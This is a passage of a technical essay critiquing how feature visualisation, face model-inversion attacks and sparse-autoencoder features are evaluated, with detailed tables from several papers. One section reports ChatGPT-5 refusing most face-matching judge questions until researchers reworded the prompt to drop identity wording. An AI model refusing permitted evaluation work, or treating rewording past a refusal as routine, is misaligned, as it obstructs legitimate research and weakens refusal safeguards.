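On ResNet50, DeepInversion and VITAL score equally well on the target model's accuracy, but CLIP recognised more than twice as many of VITAL's images. On DenseNet121, DeepInversion fell from 100% to 10.00%. All five target models classified PII's images with perfect accuracy, while CLIP's accuracy on them ranged from 1.97% to 38.47%.

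Images can therefore score 100% on the target model even if an independent judge almost never recognises them. For DeepInversion and PII, that score mainly confirms that the search succeeded. When DeepInversion generated ResNet50 images in batches of 64, CLIP classified 29.90% of them correctly. When it generated them one at a time, each image had to match the averages for all classes on its own, and CLIP's accuracy fell to 4.73% while the target model's stayed at 100%.

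VITAL's 99.90% looks more meaningful, because its search never raised the class output. But the loss nearly guarantees this result on ResNet50, which averages each channel of its last block over all positions and computes the class outputs as weighted sums of those averages. Sorting a list doesn't change its average. If the match in that layer is perfect, each channel average $\bar a_c$ therefore satisfies

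$$\bar a_c(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bar a_c(x_n)$$

and every class output equals its average over the 50 photographs. If those photographs show tigers, "tiger" will almost certainly come first.

The supplement to *VITAL* gives two examples that fit this derivation. ResNet50 gave real images of tigers a probability of 0.8625 for "tiger" and 0.1363 for "tiger cat". For VITAL's image the probabilities were 0.8609 and 0.1382, while DeepInversion's image got 0.9984 for "tiger". The results for a Maltese dog were similar. In both examples, ResNet50 gave VITAL's image about the same class probabilities as real photographs, and gave DeepInversion's image a higher probability for the correct class.

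CLIP's accuracy is much better evidence that VITAL's images are recognisable. Görgün and colleagues used a standard ViT-B/32 and averaged 80 text templates for each class name. CLIP's accuracy was 66.62% on VITAL's images for ResNet50, close to its 69.11% on real photographs.

Images that CLIP fails to recognise may still be meaningful, though. Other ImageNet classifiers recognised 80.1% to 94.4% of DeepInversion's images in Yin and colleagues' tests, far more than the 29.90% that CLIP recognised. Yin and colleagues used batches of 1,216 images instead of 64, which may explain some of the difference. But classifiers trained on the same photographs may also have learned the same cues, such as a texture that reliably separates two ImageNet classes but that CLIP doesn't associate with either.

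The low scores for MACO and Fourier are harder to explain. Both methods raise the class output directly, yet the target model often failed to name their images. Görgün and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant features that mislead the model, and ResNet50's second guess for MACO's tiger was indeed "apiary". Still, it is odd that ResNet50 recognised only 29.43% of the MACO images made on it, because in Fel and colleagues' own tests, six classifiers that played no part in the search recognised 82% to 97% of the MACO images made on a ResNetV2.

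The two comparisons used different target models and image sizes. Size clearly affects accuracy, since MACO's accuracy on ResNet50 fell to 2.10% when Görgün and colleagues made larger images, although they found these easier to read. MACO also optimises random crops that cover about a quarter of the image, so the search doesn't directly raise the output for the whole image. Neither point fully explains the discrepancy, and the MACO rows may understate what the method can do.

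### Better than a photograph

On ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised 68.17% of VITAL's images and 64.78% of the photographs. The gap is probably not due to chance. Even if a class's three images always succeed or fail together, leaving effectively 1,000 trials, the standard error of VITAL's figure is about 1.5 percentage points. When Görgün and colleagues required only that the right name be among CLIP's first five choices, VITAL also narrowly beat the photographs on ResNet50 (92.56% versus 92.23%) and ConvNeXt (90.30% versus 89.80%).

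The reference photographs differ between networks because Görgün and colleagues kept only those that the target model classified correctly. This is why the same CLIP scores between 64.78% and 70.64% on them. A weaker network presumably has an easier set, because it gets more of the hard photographs wrong.

Even so, a synthesised image can't be a truer example of a tiger than a photograph of one. The most likely explanation is that CLIP's accuracy is higher for typical images. In photographs, the animal may be far away, half hidden or next to something else with its own ImageNet class. VITAL averages the sorted activations of 50 photographs, which removes most of these differences. When Görgün and colleagues plotted activations from the target model's second-to-last layer for five dog breeds, VITAL's images fell at the centre of each breed's cluster. CLIP compares each image with an average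 over 80 descriptions, which typical images should match well.

An experiment on ResNet50 supports this explanation. Görgün and colleagues varied the number of reference photographs and, separately, added photographs from outside the class to the usual 50.

| Reference photographs | Target model's accuracy | CLIP zero-shot accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.47% | 57.60% | 40.30 |
| 10 | 99.83% | 62.37% | 48.94 |
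| 20 | 99.87% | 62.90% | 54.45 |
| 50 | 99.90% | 66.62% | 58.79 |
| 100 | 99.77% | 65.67% | 59.28 |
| 50, plus 5 from outside the class | 99.97% | 61.03% | 72.73 |
| 50, plus 10 from outside the class | 99.83% | 56.20% | 86.73 |
| 50, plus 20 from outside the class | 99.93% | 47.30% | 113.30 |

When the number of photographs rose from 5 to 50, CLIP's accuracy rose by nine points while FID got worse. Averaging explains both changes. The average of $N$ independently chosen photographs has $1/N$ of the variance of a single photograph around the centre of its class. The images become more typical and more alike, so CLIP recognises them more often, but their lack of variety worsens FID.

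A more direct test would be to run CLIP on the real photographs closest to the centre of each class. If they also scored well above 64.78%, typicality alone could explain VITAL's lead.

A preference for typical images matters in interpretability because a network's mistakes often involve unusual cases. If a tenth of the tiger photographs show a cage and the network has learned to use the bars, averaging will mostly remove the bars from the image. Görgün and colleagues partly address this for three classes by dividing the training photographs into ten clusters and making an image for each, which produced different versions of the class. The main scores, however, come from one mixed reference set per class.

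The photographs from outside the class caused a much larger drop. With 20 of them, CLIP's accuracy fell to 47.30%, but the target model still named 99.93% of the images correctly. The target model's accuracy stayed high because the class outputs are averaged, and 20 assorted photographs are too few to outweigh 50 photographs of tigers. The fall in CLIP's accuracy confirms that the reference photographs supply much of what makes the images recognisable.

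### FID and whose features it uses

FID usually uses activations from Inception-v3, but Görgün and colleagues write that they used the second-to-last layer of ResNet50. However, the values in their main table match a different column of the supplement to *VITAL*, which uses each target model's own activations. These values range from 0.20 for DeepInversion on DenseNet121 to 2,318.90 for MACO on ViT-L-32.

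This range says little about image quality, because FID depends on the size of the activations. If one network's activations are $s$ times as large as another's but otherwise identical, its means grow by a factor of $s$ and its covariances by $s^2$, so

$$\text{FID}_{\text{scaled}} = s^2\,\text{FID}$$

Multiplying the activations by ten multiplies the FID by a hundred for the same images. FID values computed with each target network's own activations can therefore rank methods on one network, but they can't be compared across networks.

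Using ResNet50 for every target puts the numbers on one scale and also changes some rankings. On DenseNet121, DeepInversion scores slightly better than VITAL in the target's own activations (0.20 versus 0.27) but worse in ResNet50's (93.26 versus 79.40). On ConvNeXt, Fourier scores better than MACO in the target's own activations but worse in ResNet50's. A claim that one method produces more realistic images may therefore depend on which network's activations the researchers chose.

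Görgün and colleagues concede that FID is aligned with their objective, so a good FID partly just shows that the optimisation worked. DeepInversion's objective is also aligned with FID. On ResNet50 it has a better FID than VITAL, 35.76 against 58.79, although CLIP recognised fewer than half as many of its images.

A low FID can also accompany very poor images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, the Fourier method had an FID of 34.87, about as low as DeepInversion's on ImageNet. The target model classified 5.97% of the Fourier method's CIFAR-10 images correctly, below the 10% expected from guessing.

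Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that feature visualisation still lacks exhaustive benchmarks and clearly defined metrics, so they used several measures and added a study with people.

### Three tasks for 58 people

The study had 58 volunteers and three tasks. In the first task, participants saw the names of ten classes and rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's image reflected each class. In the second, they saw ten sets of photographs that strongly activated an inner neuron and rated how well the synthesised images reflected each set. In the third, they saw only an image and described it in a word or short phrase.

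VITAL did best on all three tasks. Görgün and colleagues report that it received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods in both rating tasks. They scored the descriptions by using a text encoder to measure how similar each answer was to the hidden class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods'. At the 5% quantile, its similarity was about 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the others.

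The free descriptions deserve the most weight because they give participants the fewest hints. Someone who has just read "tiger" will look for stripes and may find them in an otherwise meaningless image. Görgün and colleagues recognise this bias in the first task. The second task gives no name, but it shows photographs that most strongly activate the neuron, the same kind whose activations VITAL matched. Participants were therefore more or less rating how well VITAL had met its own objective, and MACO had no access to such photographs.

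In the description task, participants didn't know the target, so they couldn't search the image for it. Each participant saw only one method's version of each target, so a clear image from VITAL couldn't reveal the answer to a murky one from MACO. The main weakness is the small sample of nine images per method. The similarity score is also rather lenient, since "dog" is presumably close to "Maltese dog" in the text encoder without being the right class.

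All three tasks test whether people can recognise the concept or match pictures, and a stock photograph would do very well on each. None tests whether people who have seen an image can predict what the network will do.

Görgün and colleagues made a small start on that question with a second study, in which 42 people judged how covering parts of a photograph affects a neuron. For class outputs, participants were right 100% of the time with VITAL and DeepInversion, 92.86% with MACO and 90.48% with Fourier. These percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method, which would put VITAL three answers ahead of MACO. The study covered only four classes. The researchers also report no results for people who saw no synthesised image, so the images may have contributed little to the high scores.

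CLIP recognised 29.90% of DeepInversion's ResNet50 images and 66.62% of VITAL's, but people made no errors with either. They were slightly less confident with DeepInversion's images (2.62 versus 2.81 out of 3). Because people scored perfectly on both, the test can't show whether VITAL's images are more informative. It does give a reason to doubt that a large difference in CLIP accuracy means an equally large difference in what people learn about the network.

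### Inner neurons

Inner neurons have no class name, so neither CLIP zero-shot accuracy nor the target model's class accuracy applies to them. For 90 neurons of ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues instead used two measures from CoSy, a framework for testing verbal descriptions of neurons. Both compare the strength of the neuron's response to the synthesised images with its response to the 50 real ImageNet images that activate it most.

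AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen synthesised image activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen real one does, so 0.5 means that neither kind tends to activate it more. MAD is the average activation for the synthesised images minus the average for the real ones.

| Method | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 0.3073 | −0.8120 |
| MACO | 0.2561 | −0.9678 |
| VITAL | 0.5556 | 0.1587 |

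VITAL's images activated the neurons about as strongly as the best photographs did. This comparison tests the images on the target model, so it would catch an attractive picture that barely activates the neuron. But we would expect roughly this result if the optimisation works, since VITAL matches its images to the photograph patches that activate the neuron most. The negative values for Fourier and MACO are more surprising, because both methods search for high activations, yet their images activated the neurons less than photographs did. The settings may be partly responsible, as they may be for the two methods' low class accuracy.

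In the second study, which covered nine inner neurons, participants judged the neurons correctly in 95.24% of cases with VITAL, 88.89% with MACO and 87.30% with Fourier. The methods ranked in the same order as in the rating task, but the differences are far smaller than the tenfold difference in high ratings.

Some of VITAL's images of hidden channels suggest findings that none of these scores would reflect. For the class "pineapple", Görgün and colleagues visualised the three most relevant channels in the last hidden layer, which seem to respond to collections of fruit. They read this as a sign of overfitting, since many training photographs of pineapples show several fruits. This could be tested by checking whether the network tends to classify a bowl of mixed fruit as "pineapple" even when it contains none.

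MACO's image for another channel activated it strongly, and VITAL showed that the channel responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies. Görgün and colleagues separated the two by grouping the photographs that activate the channel and making one image per group. Someone looking through the grouped photographs would presumably have noticed the burritos and the dogs without any synthesis. A VITAL image can add relevance weighting, which removes the parts of the photographs that don't affect the channel. Testing whether this helps would mean comparing people who see VITAL's images with people who see only the photographs used to make them.

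Görgün and colleagues avoid generators because it is unclear which parts of the result come from the target model and which from the generator. They repeat this warning when discussing diffusion models as a way to make their images more realistic. The same concern applies to VITAL in a milder form. As with MIMIC, the search can't match a feature that no layer of the target model responds to. But early layers respond to most colours and textures, whether or not later layers use them, so the orange of a VITAL tiger may come from the photographs and have no influence on the network's output.

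A control with random weights would be as useful here as for MIMIC. If VITAL's images from an untrained ResNet50 also scored well with CLIP, the photographs would account for most of VITAL's score.

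## Inverted faces: classifier accuracy checked by an independent judge

The largest check of top-1 accuracy on inverted images comes from privacy research. A face recognition network is a classifier whose classes are people. Its weights may retain enough about its training photographs for someone with a copy of the network to recover a person's likeness. Researchers measure this risk by inverting the network for one person at a time and checking whether the image shows that person. This is easier to determine than whether an image shows what a hidden channel responds to, because a judge can compare the image with real photographs of the person.

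### A second classifier as judge

Since about 2020, privacy researchers have mostly used a second classifier to judge whether an inverted image shows the target person. This classifier is trained on the same photographs as the target network to identify the same people, and an inverted image counts as a success if the second classifier's top prediction is the target person. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) introduced this practice because an inverted image may contain features that overfit the target network but mean nothing to a person.

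They tested three target networks on 1,000 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Their second classifier correctly identified these people in about 96% of real photographs. The table gives its accuracy on the synthesised images.

| How the images were made | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | face.evoLVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion without a generator | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Face generator without the target network | 0% | 0% | 0% |
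| Inversion with a face generator | 28% | 44% | 46% |

The images in the first row were meaningless patterns, yet the target networks assigned all of them to the right person. The second classifier rejected them, as intended.

The second row is a type of control that MIMIC and VITAL lack. It shows the score without any contribution from the target network, and a realistic face of no particular person scored zero. The control matters even more when the search starts from a damaged photograph. When Zhang and colleagues supplied a photograph with the centre of the face covered, inversion scored 78% to 82%, but the generator alone scored 34%, so the inversion score by itself would greatly overstate the target network's contribution.

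*Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (Chen et al., 2020) describes the second classifier as a proxy for a human observer. One of its experiments shows that this proxy works better if it is trained on more classes than the target network. The target network was trained only on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, and the generator only on 5 to 9. Inverting the network for "0" with the older method tended to produce a 6, which the target network classified as a 0, presumably because a 6 looks more like a 0 than like a 1, 2, 3 or 4. A judge trained on all ten digits recognised the intended digit in only 8% of that method's images.

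The face judges have no such advantage, since they have the same classes as the target network, one per person, and must assign every image to one of them. The Inception-v3 judges in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) reached 96.53% accuracy on test photographs from FaceScrub, another celebrity collection, and 94.87% on CelebA. But face judges aren't this reliable on every kind of image. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attempts to reconstruct training data, includes images that resemble random noise but that the judge still classifies with high confidence.

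### Twenty-seven set-ups judged again

In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025, accepted to CVPR 2026 Findings), Ho, Koh and colleagues tested the second classifier by replacing it with a vision-language model. For each inverted image, they gave the model four real photographs of the target person and asked whether the image showed the same person. The prompt told the model to allow for differences in age, lighting, hairstyle and glasses, and to answer only yes or no.

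Ho and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 as their main judge and applied it to 27 set-ups. Of these, 23 combined an inversion method, a target network and a generator, and the other four used target networks trained to resist inversion. The table shows a selection. PPA, IFGMI, PLGMI and KEDMI are inversion methods that use a generator, and FFHQ is a collection of 70,000 photographs of faces. The last column is calculated from their figures and assumes that Gemini's answers are correct.

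| Method and target network | Generator's training images | Second classifier accepts | Gemini accepts | Matches among the classifier's accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, ResNet18 | FFHQ | 91.39% | 28.37% | 29% |
| PPA, MobileNet-V2 | FFHQ | 83.37% | 47.18% | 49% |
| IFGMI, ResNet18 | FFHQ | 95.85% | 34.46% | 35% |
| IFGMI, ResNet18 | MetFaces (artworks) | 72.50% | 1.56% | 2% |
| PLGMI, VGG16 | CelebA, other people | 98.73% | 73.73% | 74% |
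| KEDMI, VGG16 | FFHQ | 42.47% | 38.07% | 40% |

In the first row, the classifier accepted 94.58% of the images that Gemini considered matches and 90.09% of those that Gemini considered non-matches. Out of 1,000 images, about 284 are matches, and the classifier accepts 268 of them. Of the 716 non-matches it accepts 645. The share of matches among the accepted images is therefore

$$\frac{0.2837 \times 0.9458}{0.2837 \times 0.9458 + 0.7163 \times 0.9009} \approx \frac{0.268}{0.914} \approx 0.29$$

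An image has a 28% chance of being a match before the classifier scores it and a 29% chance after the classifier accepts it, so acceptance is almost no evidence of a match. For PLGMI, acceptance is slight evidence against a match, because the classifier accepted 99.49% of the non-matches and 98.46% of the matches.

The KEDMI row shows that two judges' totals can be similar even when they disagree about individual images. The totals differ by only 4.4 percentage points, but the classifier accepted 44.31% of the matches and 41.33% of the non-matches, so it barely distinguished the two groups. Most papers compare average scores, which would not reveal this.

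If Gemini's judgements are correct, the classifier also ranks set-ups wrongly. PPA scores eight points higher on ResNet18 than on MobileNet-V2 when measured by the classifier, but 19 points lower when measured by Gemini. The ranking also reverses for networks trained to resist inversion. On a ResNet101, a defence called TL cut the success rate measured by the classifier from 84.69% to 34.17%, while another defence, RoLSS, cut it to 43.47%. Measured by Gemini, the rate fell only from 28.68% to 25.09% with TL, and RoLSS did better, at 19.46%. An interpretability paper that ranks methods by a classifier's accuracy could get the order wrong in the same way.

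### How good is the new judge?

All these figures are only as reliable as Gemini's answers, which they use as the ground truth. Ho and colleagues first tested candidate judges on real photographs from FaceScrub.

| Judge | Says yes, same person | Says yes, different people | Refuses, same person | Refuses, different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.84% | 4.41% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5VL | 88.51% | 5.50% | 0% | 0% |
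| ChatGPT-5, original prompt | 17.50% | 0.09% | 79.83% | 76.86% |
| ChatGPT-5, reworded prompt | 95.19% | 5.57% | 1.94% | 1.11% |

ChatGPT-5 refused most of the questions until Ho and colleagues removed the wording about identity, and then did about as well as Gemini. Refusals are a practical problem for any such judge. Counting them as "no" would have put ChatGPT-5's recognition of real matches at 17.50% instead of 95.19%.

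Gemini's answers were also fairly stable on inverted images. PPA's success rate on ResNet18 was 28.37% when judged by Gemini and 29.08% when judged by the newer Gemini 2.5. Changing the reference photographs hardly affected the result. Rephrasing the question affected it more, with a standard deviation of 3.21 percentage points, but this is small compared with the 63-point gap between the classifier and Gemini.

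Stable answers can still be wrong, and Gemini did less well when compared with people. Ho and colleagues had four people judge each of 300 inverted images from ten set-ups and kept the 215 images on which at least three agreed. Gemini said yes to 95.16% of the images that people judged to be matches and 22.88% of those they judged to be non-matches. These percentages are consistent with 59 of 62 matches and 35 of 153 non-matches.

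Gemini wrongly accepted inverted images about five times as often as photographs of different people. The sample also left out the other 85 images, more than a quarter of the total, on which the raters must have split two against two. These were the hardest cases, because there may be no clear answer to whether the image shows the person.

These errors make the true success rate lower still. If a judge says yes to a share $t$ of matches and a share $f$ of non-matches, and to a share $q$ of all images, then the real share of matches is

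$$m = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

Correcting for Gemini's error rates on photographs changes the 28.37% for PPA on ResNet18 to about 27%, while using its error rates on inverted images gives about 8%. The lower estimate is unreliable because the error rate must differ between set-ups: Gemini answered yes for only 1.56% of the MetFaces images, far below the 22.88% error rate used for that estimate. Both estimates are still far below 91.39%.

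If Gemini labels many non-matches as matches, the same errors also make the classifier's acceptance rates for the two groups look closer than they are. On the lower estimate, about three quarters of Gemini's "matches" for PPA on ResNet18 would be wrong, so the classifier may be better at telling matches from non-matches than its acceptance rates of 94.58% and 90.09% suggest.

A second comparison with human judgement also clearly favours the language model, which accepted 15.13% of non-matches, while the second classifier accepted 43.70%. But when Gemini supplied the labels, only one of the 23 set-ups without a defence had a false-acceptance rate below 43.70%, and most were above 70%. Ho and colleagues do not explain the difference or say which images they used in the human comparison. I take from their work that the standard accuracy is badly inflated, but I would treat the exact size of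 the error in any one row with caution.

### Why errors carry over between classifiers

Ho and colleagues ran a control to find out why the second classifier accepts so many wrong faces. They took inverted images that didn't match the target person and an equal number of ordinary FFHQ photographs, each paired at random with a person from FaceScrub. The classifier accepted 89.04% of the inverted images and 0.94% of the photographs. With a different architecture as the judge, the figures were 73.95% and 0.22%. Since the classifier rarely accepts ordinary photographs of strangers, something about the inverted images must make it accept them.

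The likely cause is that the two classifiers have learned similar patterns. Both were trained on the same photographs to tell the same 530 people apart, and any pattern that separates one person from the rest helps with that task, whether or not a human can see it. The search adds whatever pattern raises the target network's output, so a judge that relies on the same pattern makes the same mistake. A language model with broader training is less likely to rely on it.

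Ho and colleagues also call these images mathematically equivalent to Type I adversarial examples, which a model assigns to a class although people see something clearly different. This is true by definition, because any image that a classifier wrongly accepts fits that description, including a photograph of a look-alike, so it doesn't establish that invisible patterns cause the errors.

Look-alikes are a serious alternative explanation. A judge that must choose among 530 people will pick the nearest one, and an inverted face may have the right hair, age and jawline without being a convincing likeness. The control doesn't rule this out because it paired photographs with people at random. Such pairs would match by chance about 0.19% of the time, so the control was almost certain to give a very low figure.

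A harder control would use the photographs that the target network scores as most similar to each person. This selection is easy to do, and *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) already sorts public photographs this way to train its generator. If the second classifier also accepted most of these look-alikes, resemblance and forced choice would explain much of the problem. The case for invisible patterns would be much stronger if it rejected them.

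Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, provide some separate evidence that shared features matter. They scored the same inverted images with two Inception-v3 judges, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. The target networks were ResNet-152s, also with either standard or adversarial training.

| People from | Target network's training | Standard judge accepts | Adversarially trained judge accepts |
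|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | standard | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| FaceScrub | adversarial | 43.0% | 90.1% |
| CelebA | standard | 45.9% | 51.8% |
| CelebA | adversarial | 26.6% | 73.4% |

On both datasets, each judge accepted more images from the target network whose training resembled the judge's own. If one target network simply produced better likenesses, both judges should have accepted more of its images.

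Smith and colleagues treat neither judge as ground truth, but they conclude that the standard judge understates success on adversarially trained networks. That may be right, since such networks tend to rely on features that people can see. But the 90.1% could also be inflated, because the judge that produced it was trained similarly to the target network. Adversarial training makes a judge harder to fool with noise, as the work on CLIP showed, but it doesn't make the judge independent of a target network trained the same way. People would have to look at the images to find out whether the figure is inflated.

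The other measures in this field don't provide an independent check either. Chen and colleagues report the distance from an inverted image to the nearest real photograph of the person, but they measure it in the second-to-last layer of the same second classifier. The classifier computes its answer from that layer, so an image it wrongly identifies as the person will probably also be close to the real photographs there.

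A face-verification network avoids the forced choice because it can reject a face that resembles nobody on the list. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) uses two such networks, neither of which is the network being inverted, to compare the embeddings of the inverted face and a photograph of the target person. The image passes if their cosine similarity reaches a threshold, 0.1051 for one network and 0.1111 for the other. However, a verification network is still trained on faces, so it may share features with the target network that a general-purpose model lacks.

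### Every output is a face

The false positives are hard to spot by eye because they look like real people. In most of these set-ups, the generator was trained on public photographs of people who are not in the target network's training set. It has learned what faces look like in general and produces a convincing one from almost any input, so the search could fail completely and still return a realistic face of someone who doesn't exist.

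Realism therefore doesn't show whether the search succeeded. A good FID shows only that the generator is good. Asking people or CLIP whether the image shows a face wouldn't help, because the answer would be yes for every image, including Zhang and colleagues' control images, which the generator made without the target network.

The two IFGMI rows show how much the generator contributes. The method and target network stayed the same, but one generator had learned from photographs and the other from MetFaces, a set of 1,336 artistic renderings of faces. With the MetFaces generator, the second classifier's acceptance rate fell from 95.85% to 72.50%, while Gemini's fell from 34.46% to 1.56%. This generator evidently can't produce a good likeness of most of these people, but the classifier still accepts most of its images. Some of Gemini's rejections may be due to the painted style, since the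 prompt listed lighting and glasses as differences to allow for, but not brushwork.

Privacy researchers treat realism and accuracy as separate goals. Li and colleagues observed that generator-based searches can make faces look worse as they raise the target network's output. Their method lowered FID by 20% on average while keeping accuracy competitive. Its last step adjusts the image with projected gradient descent, a standard technique for making adversarial examples, so a classifier's accuracy on the finished images should be interpreted with particular care. FID could improve and accuracy stay the same even if the images showed the wrong people.

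Chen and colleagues computed FID only on images that the second classifier had accepted, so that it would measure how much detail a successful reconstruction reveals. But if only 29% of the accepted images match the target person, as for PPA on ResNet18, FID mostly measures how realistic other people's faces look.

### Dog breeds and other objects

Faces are an extreme case because the classes differ only in fine detail and the generator supplies everything they share. Ho and colleagues also tested two set-ups with other kinds of classes.

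| Classes | Generator's training images | Second classifier accepts | Gemini accepts | Classifier accepts, matches | Classifier accepts, non-matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | AFHQ (animal faces) | 81.98% | 74.58% | 89.11% | 61.07% |
| CIFAR-100 objects | CIFAR-10 | 66.00% | 45.00% | 76.11% | 57.73% |

For dog breeds, the two judges' totals differ by only 7.4 points, and about 81% of the images that the classifier accepted were matches. Gemini also judges breeds well on real photographs, accepting 90.08% of matching pairs and 1.25% of non-matching ones. Classifier accuracy is much more reliable here than in any of the PPA face set-ups.

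The gap is small partly because the classifier's errors offset each other. It wrongly accepted about 15.5% of all the images and wrongly rejected about 8.1%, which leaves the 7.4-point gap. It accepted 61.07% of the wrong dogs, and its accuracy looks sound mainly because only a quarter of the images were wrong.

The generator's training data may explain why so many were right. Face researchers make sure that the generator was not trained on photographs of the target people, but AFHQ contains thousands of dog photographs, probably including many of the target breeds. The target network would then only need to select a breed that the generator can already produce, as with a generator trained on tigers.

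The generator was less useful for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes to CIFAR-10's ten. For example, CIFAR-10 has cats but not tigers, which are a class in CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 the gap was 21 points, and only about 52% of the accepted images were matches. Ho and colleagues don't report how well Gemini does on real CIFAR-100 pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide, so some of its rejections may be mistakes.

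These are only two set-ups, but in both the second classifier wrongly accepted more than half of the non-matches. Errors evidently carry over from one classifier to another with images other than faces too, so they may explain part of the agreement between DeepInversion's target network and other ImageNet classifiers. The face results don't show how much of that agreement they explain, because DeepInversion used no generator and ImageNet's classes mostly differ more than two people's faces do.

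An image that two classifiers accept but people don't recognise reveals nobody's face, so it is a failure for privacy research. It could still be a discovery for interpretability, since it would show that networks trained this way respond to something people overlook. But an accuracy figure doesn't distinguish such an image from a true likeness.

A true likeness is also less useful in interpretability than in privacy research. It reveals a great deal to someone trying to extract a private face, who has no photographs of the person, but adds little for an interpretability researcher, who usually has the training photographs already.

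## Sparse-autoencoder features that CLIP scores cannot tell apart

Most internal features of a vision network have no name, unlike the outputs of a face classifier, so someone has to supply one. If that name is wrong, a high CLIPScore or top-1 concept accuracy shows only that the image fits the wrong name.

Many of these features now come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It approximates each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list,

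$$h \approx b + \sum_k z_k w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, $z_k$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Nearly all the $z_k$ are zero. A typical SAE for the image encoder DINOv3 has 16,384 features for a vector of 1,024 numbers, with about 32 of them active in any one patch of an image. Training rewards an accurate approximation with few active features and uses no labels, so the features come out numbered instead of named.

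Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the photographs, or parts of photographs, that activate it most. This often leaves several candidate names, because two features can respond to the same patches of the same birds, one to a pattern's presence and the other to its density. Some features may also reflect the SAE more than the network. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports that only 50.1% of the features in an SAE for CLIP had a reasonably close match (a cosine above 0.5) in a second SAE trained from a different random start.

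### Turning one feature up and down

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, introduced RecSAEI, which changes one feature and draws the result. For a patch with activation vector $h_p$, they multiply the feature's activation by $\gamma$ and add only the resulting change:

$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_{p,k}\, w_k$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves the patch unchanged, and 4 quadruples the feature's contribution. Keeping the original vector avoids adding the SAE's approximation errors to the picture. The edit changes only the patches where the feature is strongest, enough of them to cover 80% of its total activation. The altered vectors then pass through the rest of the encoder, and a decoder turns them into a picture. Other researchers had trained this decoder to rebuild images from such vectors.

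One bird feature responded to photographs of pale tail feathers, but it could also have been responding to the tail's pose, its prominence or a bird in flight. Turning the feature up made the tail whiter, which favours colour over the other three explanations.

The decoder is a strong image prior, so some of the change in a picture could come from the decoder instead of the feature. Gu and colleagues checked this by running the pictures back through the encoder and the SAE. The feature moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. In some of the failures it may not have moved at all, since SAE features are often exactly zero and no change counts as a failure. Even so, for more than a third of the pictures, the target model's response doesn't support the idea that they show more or less of the feature.

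DINOv3 also computes a summary vector for the whole image, which the decoder doesn't use. To picture a feature of that vector, Gu and colleagues find the patch features that influence it most and change them together. This worked better, with the right direction in 87.0% of cases.

They also compared it with following the gradient. At one strength, a gradient step raised the summary feature by 342.5 inside the network, but after decoding and re-encoding, the feature had fallen by 18.5. An equally large change built from 256 patch features raised it by 99.8 inside the network and by 33.9 after decoding and re-encoding. Like the plain inversion that produced coloured static, the gradient step raised the number without putting anything useful in the picture.

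### Predicting which photograph activates the feature

Gu and colleagues then tested whether an explanation helps predict how active a feature will be on new photographs. They chose 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and encoder, and five pairs of held-out photographs for each feature. The photographs in a pair are more alike overall than 99% of random pairs, but the feature is less than 15% as active in one as in the other. An evaluator model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, is given the explanation and both photographs and tries to pick the one in which the feature is more active. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

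The table shows five of the eight combinations. NABirds is a collection of bird photographs, and Cars is a collection of car models. SigLIP 2, like CLIP, is an encoder trained on images and texts. The text explanation is one sentence that GPT-5.6-Terra wrote after seeing the images that most activate the feature.

| Explanation | NABirds, DINOv3 | NABirds, SigLIP 2 | Cars, DINOv3 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
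|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 62.8% | 59.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% | 71.1% |
| Most activating images | 66.3% | 61.0% | 67.4% | 74.7% | 71.8% |
| Most activating images and reconstructions | 68.2% | 63.8% | 68.4% | 71.4% | 72.3% |
| Most and least activating images | 73.0% | 67.9% | 73.2% | 76.9% | 73.5% |
| Most and least activating images and reconstructions | 74.8% | 69.2% | 74.3% | 76.2% | 73.9% |

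This comes close to testing whether an image is informative. On NABirds with DINOv3, accuracy was 12 points higher with the full set of images than with the sentence. Ordinary photographs account for most of that difference. Adding the least activating photographs to the most activating ones raised accuracy by 6.7 points, and adding the reconstructions raised it by another 1.8.

Adding reconstructions to both kinds of photograph raised accuracy in seven of the eight combinations, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Each accuracy was measured on 5,000 pairs, so its standard error is at least 0.6 points. A single gain of this size is weak evidence, but gains in seven of eight combinations are more convincing.

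The exception was ImageNet with DINOv3, where the result was worse when the evaluator had no least activating images. In that case, adding reconstructions to the most activating images lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%, the largest change they caused anywhere in the test. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's coarser categories make it easier to identify the more active image, which explains why reconstructions would add little but not why they would lower accuracy. The SAE for this combination had the largest approximation error of the four DINOv3 SAEs, so its directions may mix several properties and produce misleading pictures.

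I would also have liked a control with reconstructions of the wrong feature. If those helped as much, the gain would come from something other than the feature, such as extra views of the same birds.

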